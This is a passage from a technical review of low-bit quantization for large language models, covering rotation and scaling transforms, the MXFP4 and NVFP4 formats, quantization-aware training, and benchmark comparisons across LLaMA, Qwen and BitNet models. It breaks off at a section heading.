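The first output is 2 × 14.8 − 13.2 = 16.4, as before. T is the two-dimensional Hadamard rotation, up to a constant factor. The table compares T with a simpler transform that divides the first input by 4 and multiplies the matching weights by 4. The last column uses 4-bit inputs and exact weights.

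| Transform | Weights | Inputs | Exact outputs | Outputs with 4-bit inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | [1, 3; 2, −4] | (14, 0.8) | 16.4, 24.8 | 14.0, 28.0 |
| Scaling | [4, 3; 8, −4] | (3.5, 0.8) | 16.4, 24.8 | 17.0, 24.0 |
| Rotation | [2, −1; −1, 3] | (14.8, 13.2) | 16.4, 24.8 | 16.9, 23.3 |

Without a transform, the small input rounds to 0 and its contribution disappears. Both transforms preserve most of that contribution. But scaling increases the largest weight in the second row from 4 to 8, so a 4-bit grid for that row would have a step twice as large.

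### From fixed scaling to learned transforms

*SmoothQuant* (2022) uses scaling. It divides the activations in channel j by

c_j = max|x_j|^α / max|w_j|^(1−α)

and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor. With α = 0.5, a channel whose activations reach 64 and whose weights reach 1 has a factor of 8, so both ranges become 8. The method was designed for 8 bits, where the paper reports no loss for models of up to 530 billion parameters. At 4 bits, the weights have little room to absorb the outliers. When Sun and colleagues applied only channel scaling to LLaMA-3-8B at W4A4, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing.

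QuaRot uses fixed random Hadamard rotations, most of which add no computation when the model runs. Between transformer blocks, a normalization step divides each activation vector by its length, which a rotation does not change. QuaRot can therefore merge the rotation into the weight matrices that produce these activations, and its inverse into the matrices that take them as input. A nonlinear function inside the feed-forward layers prevents this merging, so QuaRot computes an extra Hadamard transform there for every token. It then quantizes the weights with GPTQ and rounds each activation to the nearest quantized value.

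Some random rotations work much better than others. Liu and colleagues tried 100 of them on LLaMA-2-7B at W4A4, and the best beat the worst by 13 points of average accuracy. Random Hadamard rotations did better on the whole but still varied by about 6 points. *DFRot* (2024) traces the advantage of Hadamard rotations to a few rare tokens with extremely large activations.

SpinQuant learns its main rotations by minimising the quantized model's loss on 800 text samples. An ordinary gradient step would turn a rotation R into some other kind of matrix, so SpinQuant uses the update

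R′ = (I − αY/2)⁻¹ (I + αY/2) R,  with Yᵀ = −Y

where Y comes from the gradient and α sets the step size. The factor in front of R is itself a rotation, so R′ is one too. Learning took 30 minutes for LLaMA-3-8B. SpinQuant still needs fixed Hadamard transforms inside the blocks: without them, LLaMA-2-7B averaged 57.0% instead of 64.1%.

QuaRot and SpinQuant have to use the same rotation for the residual stream throughout the model, because each block adds its output to the outputs of earlier blocks. FlatQuant applies its transforms after the normalization step, so each layer's input can have a different transform, which can be any invertible matrix. A full matrix for 4,096 activations would have 16.8 million entries. FlatQuant instead arranges the activations in a 64 × 64 square and multiplies it by a small matrix on each side, and these two matrices have 8,192 entries in total. It learns them,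 along with channel scales and clipping limits, by matching each block's original output on 128 passages from WikiText2. This took 0.9 hours for LLaMA-3-8B.

Learned clipping recovered much of the accuracy that LLaMA-3-8B lost when quantized with FlatQuant. The model averaged 73.2% over six tasks at 16 bits, 67.1% with FlatQuant's transforms and scales, and 71.2% with learned clipping added. Clipping before the transform instead of after it gave only 68.6%, probably because the outliers were still concentrated in a few channels and cutting them off destroyed more information.

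### Two 4-bit floating-point formats

MXFP4, an open standard, and NVFP4, developed by Nvidia, use the same 4-bit grid. One bit stores the sign, two store an exponent and one stores a fraction, so the values lie closer together near zero. The formats differ in how they scale a block of neighbouring values.

| | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4, ±6 | the same |
| Values per block | 32 | 16 |
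| Block scale | 8-bit power of two | 8-bit floating-point number |
| Scale for the whole tensor | no | yes |
| Bits per value | 4.25 | 4.5 |

The standard rules for the block scale are

MXFP4: s = 2^(⌊log₂ max|x|⌋ − 2)  and  NVFP4: s ≈ max|x| / 6

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If the largest value in a block is 7.6, MXFP4's scale is 1 and the value becomes 6, the top of the grid. NVFP4 needs a scale of 7.6 / 6 = 1.27. The nearest available scale is 1.25 (if the tensor scale is 1), so 7.6 becomes 7.5.

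*MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues, 2026) reduces MXFP4's clipping error with a rule called Midmax. It doubles the scale when the largest scaled value is 7 or more, so that 7.6 becomes 8 instead of 6, but this gives the rest of the block a coarser grid. Applying Midmax to the weights raised average accuracy by only 0.12 points.

Quantizing in small blocks, each with its own scale, preserves much of the accuracy that the transforms were designed to protect. With one scale per token, plain rounding to W4A4 kept 25% of LLaMA-3-8B's above-chance accuracy in the SpinQuant tests. *Block Rotation is All You Need for MXFP4 Quantization* (2025) reports 60.6% accuracy for plain rounding to MXFP4 and 65.9% at 16 bits, so MXFP4 kept 83% of above-chance accuracy. These averages cover the usual five tasks, with OpenBookQA in place of HellaSwag. Ordinary 4-bit integers in blocks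 of 32, with 16-bit scales, reached 63.1% and kept 91%. The advantage therefore comes mainly from the small blocks, and MXFP4's coarse scales reduce it.

### Accuracy in MXFP4 and NVFP4

In a November 2026 study, Frumkin and colleagues varied the rotation, the rounding method and the choice of scales on six models. The table shows the lowest and highest W4A4 averages they found on the usual five tasks.

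| Model | MXFP4, worst | MXFP4, best | NVFP4, worst | NVFP4, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.0 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.2 | 49.5 | 46.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.5 | 54.0 | 51.1 | 52.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.5 | 53.4 | 50.9 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.0 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 61.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 66.6 | 65.3 | 67.4 |

The best MXFP4 and NVFP4 results differ by at most about a point, while the choice of settings changes MXFP4 results by 3 to 6 points and NVFP4 results by less. The best results are somewhat inflated because each is the highest score from many settings tried on the test itself. The Qwen3 scores are also surprisingly low. Qwen3-8B with 3-bit weights averaged about 66% on the same tasks in the GPTQ tests by Zheng and colleagues, so the prompt, the scoring or the model version probably differed.

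On average, GPTQ added 1.3 points over plain rounding in MXFP4 and 0.8 in NVFP4. Rotating within blocks of 32 added 1.2 points in MXFP4 but subtracted 0.5 in NVFP4. Raising the activations in MXFP4 from 4 bits to 6 added 1.7 points, and raising the weights to 6 bits as well added another 1.3. With 6-bit activations and 4-bit weights, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched its 16-bit scores on HellaSwag (80.1%) and WinoGrande (78.3% against 78.1%).

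*Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the four transform methods in MXFP4. At 16 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 73.8% on the usual five tasks.

| Method at W4A4 | Average | Retention | Average with GPTQ added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | 70.1 | 90% | 70.5 |
| SmoothQuant | 71.1 | 93% | 68.6 |
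| QuaRot | 65.5 | 79% | 68.9 |
| SpinQuant | 64.4 | 76% | 68.9 |
| FlatQuant | 71.3 | 93% | 71.4 |

Both rotation methods did worse than no transform, even with GPTQ. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, plain rounding reached 72.1% and GPTQ 73.5%, so most of the loss at W4A4 (4-bit weights and activations) again came from quantizing the activations to 4 bits.

### Why a rotation can hurt

QuaRot and SpinQuant rotate the whole activation vector, which spreads each outlier over thousands of values. *Block Rotation is All You Need for MXFP4 Quantization* argues that this makes blocks that were easy to round harder to round. In a sample of LLaMA-3-8B's activations, a rotation removed nearly all values above 3, which were about 1% of the total, but raised the share above 1.5 from 5% to 11%. MXFP4 represents the larger values in a block poorly because its scales are powers of two. A rotation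 confined to each block of 32 still spreads an outlier over its neighbours, but not into other blocks.

Egiazarian and colleagues tested both kinds of rotation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They averaged scores across HellaSwag, WinoGrande and two harder tests, MMLU (exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The 16-bit model scored 78.9%.

| Method at W4A4 | Integers, groups of 32 | NVFP4 | MXFP4 |
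|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | 73.1 | 74.7 | 69.3 |
| With rotation inside blocks | 74.8 | 74.1 | 70.5 |
| QuaRot, whole-vector rotation | – | 74.1 | 62.9 |
| GPTQ | 73.2 | 75.7 | 70.6 |
| MR-GPTQ | – | 75.8 | 73.7 |

The paper's own method, MR-GPTQ, combines GPTQ with rotation inside blocks and better-chosen scales. In MXFP4, QuaRot lost the most accuracy on the harder tests. It scored 12 points below plain rounding on MMLU and 11 below on GSM8K, but only 0.5 below on HellaSwag and 1.8 below on WinoGrande, so a study limited to commonsense tasks would have missed most of the loss.

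Rotation has little benefit in NVFP4 because each outlier affects only 15 other values, and the precise block scale preserves the outlier almost exactly. After a rotation, the outlier takes an equal share of the block's rounding error. Egiazarian and colleagues also show that rotation, which turns a distribution clustered near zero into a Gaussian one, raises the error in small blocks and lowers it in large ones.

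The case against whole-vector rotation in MXFP4 is not quite settled. Jokar, surveying the literature up to June 2026, notes the contrast with block rotation but does not explain it. Frumkin and colleagues found that whole-vector rotations helped MXFP4 on average, though less than block rotations did, and their best setting for Qwen3-8B used a whole-vector rotation. Many of their settings search for the block scale with the smallest squared error, which may reduce the problem with whole-vector rotation. *DuQuant++* (2026) rotates only within blocks of 32 and tailors the rotation to the outliers.

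### Earlier results on integer grids

Before these formats arrived, W4A4 methods mostly used integers with one scale per token, and whether a model still worked depended on the transforms applied. In the 2024 SpinQuant tests, SmoothQuant kept 20% of LLaMA-2-7B's above-chance accuracy (41.8% raw accuracy, against 66.9% at 16 bits), 59% of LLaMA-2-70B's and 14% of LLaMA-3-8B's. Independent tests on LLaMA3 and Qwen3, covered later, found similarly severe losses.

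Sun and colleagues compared the other three methods under one protocol, quantizing weights, activations and KV cache to 4 bits and using GPTQ for the weights. The six tasks are the usual five plus LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, so guessing averages only 29.2%. Retention is in brackets.

| Model | 16-bit | QuaRot | SpinQuant | FlatQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 69.8 | 65.0 (88%) | 66.2 (91%) | 67.5 (94%) |
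| LLaMA-2-70B | 77.1 | 75.7 (97%) | 76.1 (98%) | 76.5 (99%) |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 73.2 | 65.8 (83%) | 68.7 (90%) | 71.3 (96%) |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 80.0 | 70.5 (81%) | 71.7 (84%) | 78.6 (97%) |

The QuaRot and SpinQuant papers report similar retention for LLaMA-2-7B, 90% and 91%, each against its own baseline. For LLaMA-3-70B with plain rounding of the weights, Sun and colleagues' FlatQuant paper reports a WikiText2 perplexity of 3.8 for FlatQuant and 7.6 for SpinQuant. The SpinQuant paper, however, reports 4.1 for its own method, with nearly the same 16-bit baseline. FlatQuant's lead on this model may therefore be partly due to how Sun and colleagues ran SpinQuant.

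FlatQuant also did well on newer models, though the six-task average can hide a large loss on one task. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average accuracy fell from 70.8% to 68.6%. Most of that drop came from LAMBADA, where accuracy fell by 10 points, while the average of the five multiple-choice tasks fell by only 0.5 points.

Progress on the older models has since slowed. *Theory-optimal Quantization Based on Flatness* (2026) reports 67.8% on LLaMA-2-7B for its new method and 67.5% for FlatQuant with GPTQ, but the FlatQuant paper had already reported 68.0% with plain rounding of the weights.

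### Below 4 bits

On a symmetric integer grid, going from 4 bits to 3 raises the step from a seventh of the largest value to a third, which multiplies the squared error by more than five. Sun and colleagues tested LLaMA-3-8B with weights, activations and KV cache all at 3 bits. With QuaRot, accuracy over the six tasks fell to 30.3%, about the level of guessing. With FlatQuant it was 58.5%, or 66% retention, compared with 95% at 4 bits.

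In FlatQuant's 3-bit results, more than half of the increase in loss came from quantizing the activations and the cache. WikiText2 perplexity was 6.1 at 16 bits, 7.8 with only the weights at 3 bits, and 10.8 with the weights, activations and cache all at 3 bits. Rounding the weights added 0.24 to the loss per token, and rounding the activations and cache added another 0.33.

The KV cache can be quantized to fewer bits than the other activations without a large loss of accuracy. With everything else at 16 bits, LLaMA-3-8B averaged 72.4% with a 3-bit cache, less than a point below its baseline, and 63.1% with a 2-bit cache. Keys are more sensitive to quantization than values. Accuracy was 68.1% with 2-bit keys and 4-bit values, and 71.0% with 4-bit keys and 2-bit values. Methods that quantize all activations to 2 bits generally train the model at that precision.

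## Training experiments: adapting a model to low-bit weights

On the usual commonsense tests, quantization-aware training (QAT) has restored most of the accuracy lost when weights are rounded to evenly spaced 2-bit grids. The amount of training ranges from about eight million tokens to trillions, and more training makes it harder to tell whether the model's original ability survived the rounding or was relearned.

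### How training gets past the rounding

A network normally learns by gradient descent, which computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Rounding blocks this process. On a grid with a step of 0.2, weights of 0.27 and 0.28 both round to 0.2, so moving from one to the other doesn't change the loss, and the gradient is zero.

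The straight-through estimator avoids the problem by ignoring the rounding when it computes the gradient. One training step works as follows:

1. Round the hidden full-precision weights w to grid values ŵ.
2. Run a batch of text through the model with ŵ and compute the loss L.
3. Compute the gradient with respect to ŵ and use it as the gradient for w. Weights beyond the ends of the grid get a gradient of zero.
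4. Update w and start again.

With a learning rate η, the update for a weight inside the grid's range is

w ← w − η × ∂L/∂ŵ

If the gradient is −2 and η is 0.01, each step adds 0.02 to the hidden weight. The first step moves it from 0.27 to 0.29, which still rounds to 0.2, and the second moves it to 0.31, which rounds to 0.4. After training, only the rounded weights are needed.

The estimate is imperfect because the gradient is computed at the rounded weight, 0.2, but applied to the unrounded weight, 0.27. This mismatch grows as the grid gets coarser. In *Bit-by-Bit*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026) show a spike in the loss when training starts directly at low precision.

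### Learning from the original model

Some QAT methods use the ordinary language-modelling loss, which depends only on the probability that the model gives to the next token in the text. Others use distillation, in which the quantized model learns to match the full-precision model's probabilities for all possible next tokens. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P_original(y) × log(P_original(y) / P_quantized(y))

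Suppose the original model gives "ice" a probability of 0.6, "snow" 0.3 and all other tokens together 0.1, while the quantized model gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The divergence is then 0.6 × log 1.5 + 0 + 0.1 × log(1/3) = 0.13. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, so minimizing it trains the quantized model to match the original's probabilities for the alternatives as well as for the most likely token.

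A variant trains one transformer block at a time to reproduce the original block's output. This takes far less memory than training the whole model at once.

### Training on millions of tokens

EfficientQAT, from 2024, has two phases. The first trains all the weights, scales and offsets of each block to match the original block's output, using 4,096 text samples, or about 8 million tokens, twice. The second freezes the rounded weights and trains only the scales, across the whole model, on about 17 million tokens. *EfficientQAT* reports these averages on the usual five tasks, with groups of 128:

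| Model | 16-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit | Retention at 3 bits | Retention at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 64.9 | 64.0 | 59.5 | 97% | 82% |
| Llama-2-70B | 72.4 | 71.8 | 68.9 | 98% | 91% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.6 | 67.4 | 59.4 | 96% | 73% |
| Llama-3-70B | 75.3 | 74.0 | 67.6 | 97% | 81% |

At 2 bits, OmniQuant reached only 47.0% zero-shot accuracy on Llama-2-7B, while QuIP#, which uses a codebook, reached 60.6% on that model and 70.9% on Llama-2-70B. The amount of training OmniQuant uses did not make its evenly spaced grid more accurate than QuIP#'s codebook.

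Bit-by-Bit also trains block by block, on about 8 million distinct tokens, but lowers the precision in stages. It reduces the weights from 8 bits to 4 and then 2, and the W2A2 version then reduces the activations too. Xu and colleagues reason that each stage gives the next one a better starting point.

Their method also splits each of the 10% of input channels with the most harmful outliers into two copies. The copied weights have about half the range of the originals, so the grid can be finer. With a grid step of 0.2, a weight of 0.94 would become 0.52 and 0.42, which round to 0.6 and 0.4. These add up to 1.0, the value 0.94 itself would round to, whereas two equal halves of 0.47 would both round to 0.4 and add up to 0.8. With the extra channels and a scale for every 32 weights, a "2-bit" model needs about 2.5 bits per original weight.

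Xu and colleagues tested LLaMA-3.2-3B, which averaged 67.67% on the usual five tasks at 16 bits.

| Method | W2A16 | Retention | W2A2 | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParetoQ, shortened training | 45.79 | 33% | 35.48 | 1% |
| EfficientQAT | 55.89 | 64% | 40.10 | 16% |
| BitDistiller | 56.18 | 65% | 46.28 | 35% |
| Bit-by-Bit | 56.91 | 67% | 51.52 | 51% |

Bit-by-Bit's lead is small with 16-bit activations but more than 5 points at W2A2. The baselines were not designed for 2-bit activations, so Xu and colleagues had to add activation rounding to them. The paper's appendix describes keeping 4-bit activations in layers with severe outliers, so the W2A2 label may not apply to the whole model.

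The staged schedule seems to help. In a separate test on LLaMA-3.2-1B with 2-bit weights, training the whole model directly at that precision gave 35.1% accuracy, the level of guessing. Accuracy rose to 40.9% with training by blocks, 43.3% with precision lowered in stages, and 45.2% with channel splitting.

### Training on billions of tokens

ParetoQ's low score in that comparison is weak evidence about the method, because Xu and colleagues cut its training from 30 billion tokens to 8,192 text samples. With the full training, *ParetoQ* reports scores averaging 66.6% on the five tasks for a 2-bit LLaMA-3B, against 69.0% at 16 bits. That is 93% retention, compared with 33% for what appears to be the same model after the shortened training.

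ParetoQ trains all weights and scales together. At 3 and 4 bits, it uses a grid that includes zero. At 2 bits, such a grid would have two values on one side of zero and one on the other, so ParetoQ divides the range from −α to α into four equal parts and uses their midpoints: −0.75α, −0.25α, 0.25α and 0.75α. Training adjusts α to balance precision for outliers against precision for ordinary weights.

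LLaMA-3 8B averaged 74.6% at 16 bits. It averaged 72.3% at 3 bits (94% retention), 71.2% at 2 bits (91%) and 69.0% with three-valued weights (86%). The paper also gives 64.1% for 1-bit weights, but the PIQA score is 47.1%, below chance, so some of the numbers in that row are probably in the wrong columns.

ParetoQ's 7-point lead over AQLM at 2 bits is also doubtful. The AQLM scores come from another paper, and the 55.4% on HellaSwag looks like a raw score, while ParetoQ's 73.8% looks length-normalised. On WinoGrande, where length normalisation matters little, AQLM scored higher than ParetoQ (71.8% versus 70.0%).

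The paper's most interesting claim is that models change character between 3 and 2 bits. It measures how far training moves the hidden weights, as a share of their original size:

change = Σ|w_after − w_before| / Σ|w_before|

The weights changed by 10–20% at 3 and 4 bits but by about 40% at 2 bits and below. *ParetoQ* interprets the smaller changes as "compensation", in which weights move to nearby grid values to offset rounding errors, and the larger ones as "reconstruction", in which the model forms new internal representations. Accuracy levelled off after about 10 billion tokens at 3 and 4 bits and 30 billion at lower precision.

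The large weight changes at 2 bits and below are not enough to conclude that the model lost its old ability. In the main experiments, these models trained for three times as many steps as the higher-bit models and at twice the initial learning rate, which by itself would move the weights further. On a coarser grid, a weight must also move further before its rounded value changes. And very different weights can compute nearly the same function.

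### Three-valued weights from the start

Microsoft researchers trained BitNet b1.58 2B4T, a two-billion-parameter model, from scratch on 4 trillion tokens with weights of −1, 0 and 1 and 8-bit activations, so it has no full-precision original. The forward pass divides each hidden weight by the average magnitude in its matrix and rounds the result to one of the three values. If the eight weights in the first section's rounding example formed a matrix, their average magnitude would be 0.39 and they would become −1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1.

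*BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares BitNet b1.58 2B4T with 16-bit models of similar size. The last row of the table shows a ternary version of LLaMA-3 8B. TriviaQA consists of factual questions without answer options.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Average on the usual five tasks | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitNet b1.58 2B4T | ternary | 4 trillion | 68.4 | 53.2 | 33.6 |
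| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 16-bit | 18 trillion | 66.0 | 60.3 | 38.4 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 16-bit | 11 trillion | 64.7 | 49.2 | 46.0 |
| MiniCPM 2B | 16-bit | 1.1 trillion | 65.2 | 51.8 | 34.1 |
| Llama3-8B-1.58 | ternary, converted | – | 63.8 | 35.0 | 19.8 |

BitNet had the highest commonsense average and needed only 0.4 GB for its weights outside the embeddings, compared with 2.6 GB for Qwen2.5. It did less well on factual knowledge. Because these models differ in size, data and training, the comparison cannot show how much the ternary weights reduced accuracy. Measuring that would require an otherwise identical 16-bit model trained on the same text.

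*The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) describes a ternary model trained on 2 trillion tokens with the data recipe of StableLM-3B, a 16-bit model. The ternary model scored higher than StableLM-3B on all five tasks, including PIQA, WinoGrande and ARC-Easy. The StableLM scores came from that model's own technical report, so the two models may have been evaluated differently. *ParetoQ* also argues that claims of ternary models matching 16-bit ones relied on weak baselines.

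Training at low precision from scratch is also an inefficient way to get a low-bit model. With 100 billion tokens to train a 125-million-parameter model, *ParetoQ* found the best accuracy when about 90% of the tokens went to full-precision training and then 10% to QAT.

The converted LLaMA-3 8B shows that commonsense averages can be misleading. It scored 75.3% on PIQA and 68.6% on HellaSwag, but only 35.0% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 28.5% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives 20%. It is probably the model that *ParetoQ* says was trained on 100 billion tokens, so extensive training does not guarantee that all abilities recover together.

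### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write long intermediate steps before they answer, so a quantized model has many more chances to make a mistake than when it ranks a few fixed options. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?*, tested different ways of training quantized reasoning models on about 94,000 mathematics problems.

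Distillation recovered more accuracy than ordinary training on worked solutions. Qwen3-4B averaged 82.9% on three mathematics tests at 16 bits and 0.8% after round-to-nearest at 3 bits. Training on solutions raised the average to 61.5%, and distillation raised it to 73.6%. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a smaller model that had been trained on another model's solutions, training on solutions gave 53.1% and distillation gave 55.5%, compared with 63.6% at 16 bits.

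Starting from GPTQ instead of round-to-nearest raised the smaller model's score after distillation to 56.5%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, then raised it to 58.5%. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the round-to-nearest model raised its score only from 10.4% to 10.8%, because the model produced too few correct answers to learn from.

*Towards Quantization-Aware Training for Ultra-Low-Bit Reasoning LLMs*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2026, describes a two-stage method for the Qwen3 models. The first stage trains block by block on 4,096 samples, 80% of them reasoning examples and 20% web text. The second stage trains on 32,768 reasoning examples, using the sum of a distillation loss and a weighted version of the ordinary text loss. The text loss weights each token by the probability the original model gives it, so less probable tokens count less.

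After training with 2-bit weights, Qwen3-8B averaged 55.1% on five tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and following instructions, compared with 80.5% for the 16-bit model and 4.6% for 2-bit GPTQ. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the trained 2-bit model scored 80.4% and the 16-bit model 94.0%. But the 2-bit model's answers averaged about 10,000 tokens instead of 5,500, largely because it kept rechecking its work, so the longer answers cancel part of the speed gained from 2-bit weights.

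The two studies report different results for distillation at 2 bits. In the anonymous paper, distillation alone left Qwen3-1.7B at 2.2% on MATH-500, while the weighted text loss alone gave 22.8% and the combination 48.6%. Lv and colleagues recovered much of the lost mathematics accuracy in 2-bit models with distillation followed by reinforcement learning. They started from GPTQ and distilled at a learning rate ten times higher, which may explain the difference. The results do not conflict at 3 bits, where distillation alone gave 82.8% and the combination 82.7%.

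### Preserved or relearned ability

When training restores accuracy, the rounding may have left the underlying ability largely intact, so that training only had to correct errors, or it may have destroyed the ability, so that the model had to relearn it. The difference matters in practice because a relearned ability returns only where the training data covers it.

Giving the full-precision model the same extra training would help separate the abilities the quantized model retained from what it newly learned. If the full-precision model also improved, part of the quantized model's score would reflect new learning. Tests far from the data used in the extra training would also help, since good results there must come mostly from abilities the model had before it.

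Training only the quantized model can badly distort measured retention. In *EfficientQAT*, the original LLaMA-7B scored 34.6% on MMLU at 16 bits. After training on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers, its 4-bit version scored 41.2% and its 2-bit version 32.6%. The 2-bit model therefore retained 79% of the above-chance accuracy of the 16-bit model, which had no Alpaca training, but only 47% of that of the Alpaca-trained 4-bit model.

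The same paper comes closest to comparing models with equal training, but its model answers questions about images. After instruction training, LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 59.6% at 16 bits, 58.8% at 4 bits, 58.2% at 3 bits and 55.4% at 2 bits. The comparison is imperfect because instruction training updated small added matrices in the 16-bit model but the quantization scales in the low-bit models, which had also gone through an extra stage of block-wise training. None of these studies compares low-bit models on the usual commonsense tasks with a full-precision model that had the same extra training.

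Scale-only training provides good evidence that much commonsense ability survives in the rounded weights themselves. With 2-bit weights in groups of 64, Llama-2-7B averaged 40.7% before training, or 19% retention. Training only the scales, with every 2-bit code frozen, raised this to 55.7%, or 69% retention. With one adjustable number per 64 weights and 17 million training tokens, the model could have learned little new common sense, so most of the recovered ability was probably already in the rounded weights, hidden by badly chosen scales.

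Lv and colleagues provide the best evidence on tests far from the training data. They trained Qwen3-4B only on mathematics but also tested it on science questions (GPQA-Diamond, where guessing gives 25%) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

| Test | 16-bit | 3-bit GPTQ | 3-bit trained | 2-bit GPTQ | 2-bit trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.3 | 90.1 | 93.5 | 4.8 | 78.3 |
| GSM8K | 94.5 | 91.7 | 93.5 | 5.3 | 83.0 |
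| GPQA-Diamond | 56.1 | 38.1 | 45.8 | 20.7 | 25.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 48.4 | 20.8 | 38.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At 3 bits, training on mathematics also restored much of the lost accuracy in science and programming, which suggests that the ability was still present. At 2 bits, the same training restored accuracy only in mathematics. This pattern fits ParetoQ's distinction between compensation and reconstruction better than the weight changes do. Programming accuracy at 2 bits depended on the training data. In the anonymous study, whose training examples included code, a 2-bit Qwen3-4B reached 19.5% on LiveCodeBench.

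A 2-bit model probably has to relearn only part of its original ability. When *Towards Quantization-Aware Training for Ultra-Low-Bit Reasoning LLMs* used only web text for the first stage of training, Qwen3-8B scored 63.4% on the usual five commonsense tasks but 5.3% on MATH-500. With the same number of reasoning examples instead, it scored 55.1% on the commonsense tasks and 42.3% on MATH-500. About 8 million tokens had brought its MATH-500 score close to the 43.4% that BitNet b1.58 2B4T, a smaller model, reached after 4 trillion. So few examples could not have taught mathematics from nothing. The original weights probably still held much of what was needed, and the training targets, which were the original model's block outputs, probably supplied some of the rest.

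Xu and colleagues report that accuracy was better preserved at 2 bits. After training on general text, their 2-bit Qwen2.5-7B scored 77% on GSM8K and 70% on MMLU, compared with 80% and 71% at 16 bits. These scores are hard to reconcile with the collapse of Qwen3-8B after training on web text, and with Xu and colleagues' own remark that Qwen models lost more accuracy than others. Finer groups and split channels may have preserved more of the model, but confirming this would require testing their method and the one used for Qwen3-8B on the same model.

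## Independent comparisons under one protocol

The studies in this section compare existing methods on the same model, with the same calibration text and tests. In these comparisons, models with well-quantized 4-bit weights consistently lose little accuracy on commonsense tests, while 2-bit GPTQ and AWQ reduce the accuracy of models of up to 8 billion parameters to near chance. The 3-bit results differ widely between studies, and some of the differences appear to come from faulty runs. Several evaluators were also not neutral, because they had designed one of the methods they tested.

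### LLaMA3 in 2024

Huang and colleagues, whose GPTQ scores for LLaMA3-8B appeared in the first section, ran nine PTQ methods on LLaMA3 with the same calibration samples. Methods that group weights used groups of 128. At 16 bits, the 8B model averaged 68.6% on the usual five tasks and the 70B model 75.3%.

| Method | 8B, 4-bit | 8B, 3-bit | 8B, 2-bit | 70B, 4-bit | 70B, 3-bit | 70B, 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
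| RTN | 63.9 | 40.2 | 36.0 | 74.3 | 48.0 | 35.6 |
| GPTQ | 67.3 | 61.7 | 36.2 | 74.9 | 70.6 | 45.4 |
| AWQ | 68.2 | 64.4 | 34.9 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 35.7 |
| QuIP, no groups | 67.1 | 63.7 | 36.8 | 74.5 | 72.5 | 48.7 |
| SliM-LLM | 67.9 | 64.5 | 40.8 | 75.1 | 73.3 | 61.5 |
| DB-LLM | – | – | 51.8 | – | – | – |

On the 8B model, AWQ kept more of the above-chance accuracy than GPTQ at 4 bits (99% against 96%) and 3 bits (88% against 79%), but at 2 bits both were close to guessing. AWQ's lead was much larger without groups, where the 3-bit averages were 57.8% for AWQ and 44.9% for GPTQ. Round-to-nearest kept 86% of the above-chance accuracy at 4 bits and 15% at 3 bits.

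At 2 bits, DB-LLM kept half of the 8B model's above-chance accuracy, and SliM-LLM came second in the study with 17%. DB-LLM splits each 2-bit weight into two 1-bit parts and then fine-tunes the model to imitate the original, so its lead over GPTQ and AWQ is partly due to training. SliM-LLM gives more bits to the groups of weights that matter most. Wei Huang, the study's first author, also helped design SliM-LLM.

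The 70B model held up better, though not with every method, so size alone did not prevent a collapse. At 2 bits, it kept 66% of its above-chance accuracy with SliM-LLM, 34% with QuIP, 26% with GPTQ and 2% with AWQ.

Huang and colleagues describe the results of BiLLM, another of Huang's methods, as reasonable at a nominal 1.1 bits. On the 8B model, its WikiText2 perplexity was 28, against about 210 for 2-bit GPTQ. But its average accuracy was 37.9%, or 9% retention, so the much lower perplexity came with almost no gain in correct answers.

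With SmoothQuant, which also rounds activations, the 8B model averaged 68.3% at W8A8, 64.6% at W6A6 and 35.5% at W4A4, which is about the level of guessing. The 70B model averaged 61.6% at W4A4, or 66% retention. SpinQuant's much higher W4A4 scores in the same table probably use a different scoring rule, as noted earlier.

Further training did not always help. Huang and colleagues also tested QLoRA, which freezes the 4-bit weights and trains small added matrices. Training on the Alpaca data set lowered the 4-bit LLaMA3-8B's five-task average from 67.3% to 64.5% and its MMLU score from 62.5% to 56.7%. The same method had raised the original LLaMA-7B's MMLU score from 35.1% to 38.4%. Huang and colleagues suggest that LLaMA3, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, had little to gain from such a small data set.

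A shared protocol makes the methods comparable within a study, but it doesn't guarantee that each one was run well. *First-Order Error Matters*, the paper that introduced FOEM, reports that 3-bit round-to-nearest kept 59% of Llama3-8B's above-chance accuracy with the same group size, compared with 15% here. Round-to-nearest uses no calibration data, so the gap probably comes from differences in how the two teams set the quantization grid.

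### Qwen3 and the claim that newer models are more fragile

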